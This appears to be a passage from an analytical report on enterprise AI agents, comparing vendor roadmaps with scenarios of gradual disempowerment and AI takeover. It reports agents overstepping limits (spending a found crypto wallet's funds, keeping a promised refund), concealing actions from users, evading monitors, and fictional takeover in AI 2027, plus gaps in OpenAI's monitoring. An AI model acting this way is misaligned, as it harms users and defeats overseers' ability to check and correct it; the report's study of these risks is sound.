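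These cases are not a fair sample of what a business would experience, because they come largely from training and testing. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* notes that six of them involved unreleased models. The agent in the Medicare case lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during training and testing and extended its monitoring.

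The delays are harder to dismiss, because OpenAI took months to notice some of what its own agents had done, despite having more expertise in them than any customer could have. A wholesaler with 100 agents and two supervisors should not expect to do better without a lot of help.

### What vendors tell investors and developers

In its fiscal 2026 results announcement, Salesforce quoted Marc Benioff calling the company "the operating system for the Agentic Enterprise", with people and agents on "one trusted platform". In its annual report for the same year, Salesforce warned that its AI may be inaccurate, unreliable or harmful in ways that are "difficult to anticipate, detect or control". It added that poor monitoring or oversight, by Salesforce or others, could keep its AI from working as intended.

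Microsoft's stage model ends with agents that run whole processes while people check in when needed. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Microsoft told investors that human review "may be required" for agents that act autonomously, and that its AI could expose it to legal liability.

These warnings are weaker evidence than they look because companies list every risk they can think of, including natural disasters in Salesforce's case. They do this partly so that shareholders cannot later claim they were not warned. Neither a keynote nor a risk section contains an estimate of how often agents fail, which is what a customer would most like to know.

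At SAP's launch event, Christian Klein insisted that language models should deliver "accurate, compliant, and secure outcomes". In a presentation to financial analysts, SAP (2026) reported a "0% error rate" for a model that used Joule Studio to find and use SAP's programming interfaces, compared with about 60% for the model alone. The comparison rests on 60 runs across six tasks. Even if all 60 runs used Joule Studio and none failed, the true error rate with Joule Studio could plausibly be as high as 5%. If only half of them used it, the rate could be nearly 10%.

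Contracts can matter more than either kind of statement. When a customer gives another company's software access to its data, Salesforce provides no warranty for the security or integrity of that access. If another vendor's agent scrambled the addresses in a retailer's Salesforce records, the retailer would probably have to seek compensation from that vendor, whose own contract may limit what it owes.

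### Who is liable

The visions hold people accountable in general but don't specify who would pay for a particular mistake. The loss on a wrongly paid invoice could fall on the company, the vendor that sold the agent, the developer of the underlying model, or the employee who forgot to update the procedure. The agent cannot bear the loss because it has no legal personhood and therefore owns no money or property. An employee who had seven seconds to read an action might reasonably object to bearing "final accountability" for it.

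The problem is greatest in a very small company. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who gives agents their first instructions and then leaves them unsupervised. One agent collects market data from websites and may have broken their terms of service. Another searches patents for product ideas and may have used somebody else's invention. A third prepares forecasts for investors and may have misled them.

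An employer is often liable for what employees do at work, but Kolt notes that it is difficult to hold a founder liable in the same way for what autonomous agents do. People harmed by the agents may have nobody to claim from if courts decide that the founder is not liable. If courts decide otherwise, the founder of a one-person billion-dollar company carries the legal risk of thousands of actions a day that no human has reviewed. Investors would presumably want to know which rule applies before agreeing on a valuation.

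### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Vendors have made more progress on stopping agents. SAP's hub can withdraw access, and OpenAI sells access to models with a monitor that can stop a conversation if an agent seems to be misreading its instructions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

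OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that the company's monitor can miss problems and can flag legitimate work. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor reacts, and stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done. The monitor also covers only some of the ways customers connect to OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions, which keeps a person in the loop where an autonomous enterprise would move people above it.

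How much a company can undo depends on the action. It can restore a deleted record from a backup, as Lemkin did, but it cannot take back a price list that an agent emailed to a rival by mistake. Mistakes also become harder to undo the longer they go unnoticed. If a company took 54 days to notice a fault, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, an agent taking 200 actions a day would have taken 10,800 more by then, and other agents would have relied on some of the results.

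A company could plan for agents' failures by sorting actions according to whether it can reverse them. Agents would be free to take reversible actions, such as drafting an order. Irreversible actions, such as sending money abroad, would require a person's approval or at least a delay of several hours. The delay would slow agents to nearer human speed, but only for the actions where speed is most dangerous.

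### Keeping the skill to check

A supervisor has to know what a correct result looks like. Today's supervisors mostly learned this by doing the work. If agents process every invoice for ten years, the company may have supervisors who have never processed one and can tell that an agent has finished but not whether the result is correct.

McKinsey partly addresses this by calling for specialists who handle exceptions and safeguard quality, and by telling companies to invest heavily in training. It also reports that people without technical backgrounds learn to manage agents as quickly as trained engineers. This should help recruitment, but someone can manage a process without knowing when its output is wrong.

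One fairly inexpensive solution would be to have staff handle a few cases a week by hand, without seeing the agent's result first. This would keep them in practice and give the company an independent measure of how often the agent disagrees with a person. If the company handles 2,000 invoices a week, 40 would be enough to start with. This would be harder for a company that has already let its clerks go.

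### When every agent depends on the same supplier

When a clerk falls ill, the other clerks can carry on, but if the model behind a company's agents stops working, all of the agents may stop at once, including those that check the others. A faulty update could be worse, because the agents would keep working and all start making the same mistake at the same time.

Forrester sees this risk in SAP's choice of Anthropic's Claude as its main reasoning model, and expects boards in regulated industries to be discussing the dependence within two years. Salesforce also warns investors that an outside supplier could change, suspend or end access to the models the company uses.

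SAP and McKinsey have partial answers. SAP offers many other models, and McKinsey advises companies to keep their agents' logic and data separate from any one vendor's technology. These measures make switching models possible but not quick, because a new model may respond differently to the same instructions. A bank would have to test its mortgage agents again before trusting them with loans. It could rehearse the switch once a year, as companies already practise recovering from a data-centre fire.

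### Mistakes and misaligned goals

Most of the promised controls assume an agent that tries to do its job but sometimes makes mistakes. A misaligned agent, by contrast, takes actions its developer or user did not authorise and would not have wanted. The model that spent money from the cryptocurrency wallet did not mistake the wallet for its own. In its written reasoning, it first questioned whether it had permission, then decided to go ahead because it had found the wallet's details in public. It later returned to whether this was ethical and reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

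Checking a random sample of an agent's actions gives a fair picture of its honest mistakes, because they are as visible in the log as correct actions. Sampling works less well if the agent also hides what it did. In 25 of METR's 44 incidents, the agent both went beyond its task and took some step to deceive, and in five of those its concealment could have fooled a user who looked more closely. A supervisor who reads only the agent's own summary of its work would be especially vulnerable to such deception.

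McKinsey writes about embedding a company's values in its agents, but its governance plan does not discuss agents that conceal their actions. SAP's agent mining could reveal some of these agents because it compares what an agent did with what it should have done. OpenAI addresses the problem most directly, with a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. It does this because its own agents have misbehaved. None of these products was built to determine whether such agents could eventually take control of a company from people.

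### The reply that people fail too

Advocates of agents can fairly answer that human processes set a low standard. Salesforce's annual report lists errors and deliberate acts by employees and contractors among the causes of security breaches. In Australia, people left a warning from OpenAI unread for about a day and a half in an inbox meant for such warnings. Companies can also log every step an agent takes, which few do for a clerk.

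The reply is strongest for routine work. If clerks handle 2,000 invoices a day and get 1% wrong, they make 20 mistakes. An agent that gets 0.2% wrong would make four, so a company that refused to use it because it is imperfect would have 16 more mistakes a day.

But the average doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. A clerk who misses the meeting about a new policy puts 50 invoices a day at risk, and a colleague may notice. If nobody updates the agent's instructions, all 2,000 daily invoices are at risk until somebody outside the process complains. A company comparing agents with people should therefore look at the worst day as well as the average one, and keep enough people who know the work to get through such a day.

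## Industry roadmaps compared with scenarios in which people lose control

Most industry roadmaps end with agents doing the work while people set the goals, handle exceptions and keep the power to stop the agents. Writers on loss of control ask what would keep people in that role once a company had no other use for them. Some of these writers expect gradual disempowerment, and others expect a deliberate takeover by AI.

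### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also simply because institutions need their work. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. A coffee company has to pay the farmers, drivers and baristas it needs, and their wages make them customers whom other companies want to please. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%.

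Replacing people would weaken both kinds of influence. A strike costs a company nothing if agents already do the strikers' jobs, and people without wages have less to spend, so companies gain less by serving them. Governments could change similarly. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil. Oil-funded states often have less reason to listen to their citizens because they do not rely on them for revenue.

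One institution might not be able to correct another. If a government taxes AI companies to support unemployed people, those people come to depend on a state that has less need of them. The companies can also use their profits to lobby against rules that would protect jobs.

All of this could happen even if no AI system wanted power and each agent did exactly what its company asked. Kulveit and colleagues think people might grow richer for a while as they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worst case, machines would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities.

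### How a company could stop answering to its owners

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described one way people could lose control in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as profit or customer ratings, but these are only stand-ins for what people want. A company's agents might first raise its ratings by improving the product. Later they might find it easier to manipulate customers or hide complaints. Something similar happened on a small scale in the vending-machine simulations, where an agent told to maximise its bank balance promised a customer a refund and then kept the money.

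Christiano expects people to notice such problems and fix the targets for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to follow. Investors would still "own" increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world. But their advisers would by then be AI systems, which would mostly persuade the investors that they had succeeded.

AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* focuses on trade between companies. Its scenario begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software works so well that companies use it to replace managers, and eventually some chief executives. Companies that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies find it faster to deal with each other, and form a "production web" of mining, construction, power and manufacturing businesses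 that needs nothing from outside.

At first, people benefit from cheap goods, and the workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and stop using them, which leaves regulators without records to audit. Directors can no longer tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies keep expanding and eventually use up the farmland, water and air that people need to survive.

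Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate too. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them. Making one company behave well might therefore achieve little, since a faster rival would take its business.

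*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is a takeover scenario, so the AI's goals matter much more. A fictional developer, OpenBrain, uses its own models to do its research. By mid-2027, hundreds of thousands of copies of one model, Agent-3, work like a company inside OpenBrain, with their own managers. Staff are reluctant to take Agent-3's advice on strategy, but grow more willing as its short-term recommendations turn out well.

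Its successor, Agent-4, runs much of OpenBrain's daily operation, including its cybersecurity. Training has rewarded it for success and for appearing honest, and it has ended up with goals its developers did not intend. Safety researchers find signs of this and write a memo, which somebody leaks to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a more capable successor that is loyal to Agent-4. By 2028 this successor still needs the authorities' permission for major decisions, but it nearly always gets it. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

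*AI 2027* describes people giving up control through a series of decisions, each made for a respectable business or security reason. It does not predict that handing a company's operations to AI must end in disaster. In its alternative ending, the committee votes the other way, the US government brings in outside experts to oversee the project, and people stay in control.

### A company with AI in every job

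The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines more automation than the last stage of the industry roadmaps does, but he does not expect a catastrophe. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he describes a Google in which AI does every job, including the chief executive's. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such companies will work.

Patel thinks the main advantage of AI workers would be that a company could copy them. Today Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, learns about the company from summaries and meetings. An AI chief executive, "mega-Sundar", could replace 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, review every change to the code and answer every customer. The copies would pass back to the original what they had learned. Patel suggests Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for this one job.

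A successful company could also copy itself whole. Human companies struggle to do this because much of their know-how is in their employees' heads. Patel draws on Coase to conclude that companies will probably get much larger, since copies of one AI can coordinate so easily. If he is right, the technology that makes a one-person company possible could also create enormous rivals for it. He still expects markets to discipline these companies, because a business that plans everything internally can lose track of what customers will pay for.

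Patel argues that copies of one AI would not have private interests that conflict with the company's. Economists call such conflicts the principal-agent problem. But he says in a footnote that the problem would get worse between the AI managers, who know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who know "roughly nothing". These shareholders are in much the same position as Christiano's investors. Patel is optimistic mainly because he expects profit to remain a good guide to what people value, which Christiano doubts.

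### Where the roadmaps stop

The table sets these accounts beside the industry's stages.

| Stage | What industry and other optimists expect | What risk writers expect | Who can still say no | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Staff do the same work faster | Little loss of control, but growing reliance on AI's suggestions | The employee, at every step | More AI subscriptions |
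| Agent colleague | Agents complete tasks that people assign | Teams with AI outcompete people without it | The employee or manager who reviews the work | Fewer openings for beginners |
| Agent-operated process | People set direction and deal with exceptions | A midpoint, at which people begin to lose the skill to check | The manager above the loop, if a problem comes to light | More output per employee |
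| Agent-run company | One founder directs agents, or AI fills every job as in Patel's essay | Owners approve decisions they cannot judge | Directors, shareholders, courts and regulators | A human board with few or no staff, which rarely rejects a proposal |
| Economy of such companies | Large companies that copy themselves, with markets to discipline them | Companies trade mainly with each other, and people depend on them | Governments acting together, or possibly nobody | Fast growth, cheap goods and a falling share of income from wages |

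Microsoft's 2025 roadmap ends at the third row, with companies that are "human-led, agent-operated". McKinsey's ends at the same row. Gartner uses the term "autonomous business" but insists that people will still guide it. Altman and Amodei go one row further with their forecasts of a one-person company, but that person is still in charge. None of these vendors or consultancies offers a plan for the last row.

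There are good reasons for the roadmaps to stop with a person above the loop, since agents cannot yet run even a small shop reliably and managers are unlikely to buy a plan that ends with their own removal. But the roadmaps do not explain why the process would end there. Companies move people above the loop because having a person approve each action slows the agents down. If agents also get better at handling exceptions and setting policy, the person above the loop will slow them down in the same way.

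*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the third row as a sandwich in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and a shrinking layer of people takes responsibility for the results. In its economic model, this arrangement is fragile because checking the work becomes the bottleneck, and the number of people who can check it does not grow as fast as the work.

People may face competitive pressure from AI well before agents can run anything alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If people in those teams let the AI's judgment replace their own, and the teams still win on speed, important work could drift away from what people value even though every team includes a person.

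People could also leave companies in a different order than the industry expects. In the industry's roadmaps, managing agents is the job that remains for people. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, dates the first companies without human workers to 2032 and calls them mostly gimmicks. In the years that follow, many companies have a human board and some human employees but almost no human managers.

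### Whether competition punishes companies that keep people in charge

Consultancies and writers on AI risk agree in part about how competition affects human oversight. McKinsey warns that slow companies may fall behind, and does not want supervision to hold agents to a human pace. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect strict human oversight to put companies at a serious competitive disadvantage. They treat this pressure as a cause for concern, while McKinsey uses it to urge companies to move quickly.

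So far, the evidence mostly suggests that a company can lose more by removing people too early than by keeping them too long. Klarna decided that it had cut human service too far, and people constantly had to fix problems in the shops that agents ran. Better agents could reverse this, so the size of any future disadvantage from keeping people matters a great deal.

Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the less supervised one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 8%. After 20 years, the more supervised company still accounts for about 41% of their combined size. If the growth rates are 20% and 10%, its share falls to about 15%. People could live with the first outcome for decades. The risk writers' argument depends on an outcome closer to the second, and none of them has measured the difference in growth rates.

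Supervision can also pay for itself. Say it costs $2 million a year and prevents a disaster that would otherwise have a 2% chance of happening each year and cost $200 million. It saves $4 million a year on average, so a sensible owner would pay for it. But about 90% of unsupervised companies would get through five years without a disaster, and each would have saved $10 million by then. Investors who compared results at that point would mostly favour the companies that took the risk.

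Limited liability makes this worse. A company with only $50 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year, which is less than the price of supervision. Its owners would gain by dropping the supervisors, and the victims of a disaster would bear most of the losses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns of companies keeping the profits from automation and leaving the catastrophic risks to everyone else.

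Compulsory insurance could make supervision the cheaper option. An insurer that had to cover the full $200 million would charge an unsupervised company at least $4 million a year, twice the cost of supervision. Competition would then favour the company that kept its supervisors, as long as they prevented disasters. The competitive disadvantage of human control therefore depends partly on the law.

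Kulveit and colleagues support laws that require human oversight of critical decisions but expect them to be mainly stopgaps. The more profit such a law costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries without one may grow faster. In one version of Critch's scenario, countries with strict rules loosen them to avoid falling behind.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply from August 2025, is more hopeful about cooperation because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and trustworthy AI could help them reach agreements. It seems fair to ask, as the reply does, why the few dozen people in charge would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. The argument is strongest for the leading developers and applies less well to thousands of ordinary companies deciding how many supervisors to keep. Those companies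 would need a government to set the rules.

### Whether authority survives when nobody can check the work

A board's power to reject proposals is useful only if the directors can recognise a bad one. In *AI 2027*, the authorities keep their formal power throughout 2028 but have no reliable way to learn that the AI has corrupted the system that monitors it. Outsiders would struggle to tell a board in the same position from one with an honest and brilliant adviser, because both would approve nearly everything and would probably report excellent results.

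However, shareholders already own companies whose work they do not understand. Few investors in a bank could check its loans. Christiano concedes that the early loss of control would look much like today's corporate lobbying, or like managers who put their own interests before the owners'.

Shareholders can oversee a company because they can learn about it from people who do not share its managers' interests. Auditors examine the books, rivals poach its staff, ambitious deputies criticise the boss and unhappy employees talk to journalists. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 only because OpenBrain still employs people who can recognise the danger and one of them leaks the memo. Patel's company would have no such employees, because he imagines all its workers as copies of one AI. They would not compete for promotion or disagree much, which would make the company efficient but also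 very hard for outsiders to learn about.

Some of these checks could survive in another form, such as outside auditors who use AI from a different developer. The legal scholar Robert Rhee proposes further protections for owners in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (2026). Owners could write duties of loyalty into an AI manager's contract, reserve certain decisions for themselves, monitor the AI closely and keep the power to remove it. They would have a reason to monitor it because they might have to pay for harm it did to others.

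This is a sensible plan, but removal works only if the owners notice that something is wrong and have someone else who can run the company. Owners could test whether their directors notice problems by having an outside firm slip ten seriously flawed proposals a year in among the real ones, with safeguards to stop any from taking effect. Directors who normally catch half of such flaws would have about a one in a thousand chance of missing all ten, so a board that did miss them all would almost certainly be approving things it did not understand.

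### Whether people could take the work back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way ever to get it back. Delegation alone does not meet this definition, since people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. No company in the industry's case studies has come close to this kind of disempowerment.

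One company can reverse course much more easily than a whole economy. Suppose 50 companies each employ 100 accountants, and one of them replaces all of its accountants with agents. If it changes its mind, it needs to hire only about 2% of the 4,900 accountants still working at the others. But if 45 companies have made the switch, those 45 would need 4,500 accountants, and only 500 would still be doing the work. Many former accountants could return in the first few years. After 20 years, few of them would remember how to do the work, and hardly anyone new would have learned it.

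People might stop learning these skills even sooner. Kulveit and colleagues point out that students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. Requiring managers to prove that AI cannot do a job before they hire a beginner could have a similar effect. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the result as a cycle in which institutions bypass human judgment because it is slow and expensive, people get less practice at judging, and bypassing them then seems even more reasonable.

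Dependence is another obstacle. In Critch's story, governments cannot shut down the automated companies without fighting both the companies and the people who rely on them. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world in which people have delegated work to 100 billion AI "employees" and almost everyone doing anything, loosely counting AI systems, would oppose going back. His scenario goes further than Critch's because it assumes that AI systems would resist.

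AI could also help people keep their skills. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that cheap AI-assisted practice could replace some of the experience that junior jobs used to provide. A trainee accountant might work through hundreds of realistic cases in a month, including kinds of fraud that most accountants never see. This could work well for a company that wants to keep its supervisors competent, but it would have to pay for the training before an emergency, and companies under pressure to cut costs may well skip it.

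### Whether ownership and law would keep people in control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the strongest economic objection to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI did all the work, wages would disappear, but the income would go to the owners of companies and machines, who are people. Even if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. Competition wouldn't force anyone to let AI own property either, because an owner could give an AI complete freedom to make money and still keep the profit. People would therefore still be the customers companies have to please.

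The reply accepts that this could leave most people powerless, since somebody whose only asset is the ability to work would own nothing that produced an income. The reply's author expects power to become concentrated among a few owners, executives and officials, and thinks this or a disaster caused by badly misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as every human losing power to well-aligned AI. That is one person's rough guess, but it points to a gap in the argument, because the loss of wages explains much better why workers would lose influence than why owners would.

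In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered with two historical examples. Kings began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth from industry. But aristocrats could not simply buy shares in every new factory, whereas many people today can invest in a fund that holds most large companies. Such a fund would protect investors only if the new wealth appeared in companies whose shares the public could buy.

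In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett draws the opposite lesson from the aristocrats' decline. He notes that most people do not regret it, and argues that a peaceful loss of human power might also be good from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, whose lives improved, which weakens the comparison. If AI systems gained the power, Barnett's conclusion would depend heavily on whether the systems' lives could also go well or badly.

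*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's real control, since it might carry out their wishes better than they could themselves. One version of this idea would give everyone an AI representative to look after their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* supports such representatives but argues that people would also need states and other institutions designed to protect their power. Even if a representative explains to a citizen why a new law is harmful, it cannot make the government care about that citizen's vote.

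Some legal scholars want to make AI-run companies answer to the courts. Arbel and colleagues (2026) propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI runs. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The AI would need the company's money and computers to pursue its goals, so the threat of losing them in a lawsuit should give it a reason to obey the law. The A-corp would also help with a problem Kolt raised, that victims of solo founders might have nobody to sue.

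Liability works best for harm that a court can identify, such as an unpaid supplier or a polluted river. The companies in Critch's scenario sell people excellent goods at low prices, which makes harm hard to prove. People's gradual loss of influence would be even harder to bring to court, because no single company would have caused it.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues rely on politics to address gradual disempowerment. They argue that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute money to those who lose their jobs. The law does give people and governments these powers, and in democracies today they are a strong safeguard. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting will remain effective once governments no longer need citizens' work, taxes or military service, so pointing out that people will keep the vote does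 not settle the disagreement.

### Whether change will be slow enough to correct

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of what these scenarios share. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to adopt them and their spread through society. That spread may require companies to reorganise and laws and customs to change, and they argue that it is slow wherever safety is critical. They regard AI as a tool "that we can and should remain in control of", and think that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Kapoor still defended this view in February 2026 on the podcast Future Knowledge.

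The adoption figures support the argument that companies will adopt AI slowly. AI models have improved very quickly, yet few of the organisations in McKinsey's surveys use agents at scale in any single function, and many of SAP's customers are still moving off old software. If companies take decades to reorganise around agents, governments will have time to write insurance rules, and companies will have time to learn which jobs still need people.

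Slow adoption is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, however, because their scenario already unfolds slowly. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from saying that AI's effects will arrive gradually to saying that it resembles earlier technologies. A technology could spread as slowly as electricity and still be the first that can replace managers as well as machines. Slow adoption elsewhere also doesn't rule out the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the decisive mistakes happen inside one AI developer before most businesses can use its best models.

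The scenarios also rest on a questionable assumption, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points this out in a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. If progress stalled when agents could run a process but not a company, the handover might stop about where the industry's roadmaps do.

A slow loss of influence would at least give people more chances to respond than a sudden takeover would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until the problem is easier to understand and better AI could help to solve it. This suggestion is reasonable for measures that would be expensive today, such as restricting what agents may do, but less convincing for training people and keeping records, which are cheap now and hard to replace later.

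Responding in time also depends on noticing the loss of control, and companies currently publish very little that would help. Their annual reports give revenue and headcount but not whether people or AI made the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and how much money it spends without supervision. A company with good logs could probably estimate the spending. The share of decisions is harder to measure, because a director who signs whatever the AI recommends would still count as having made the decision.
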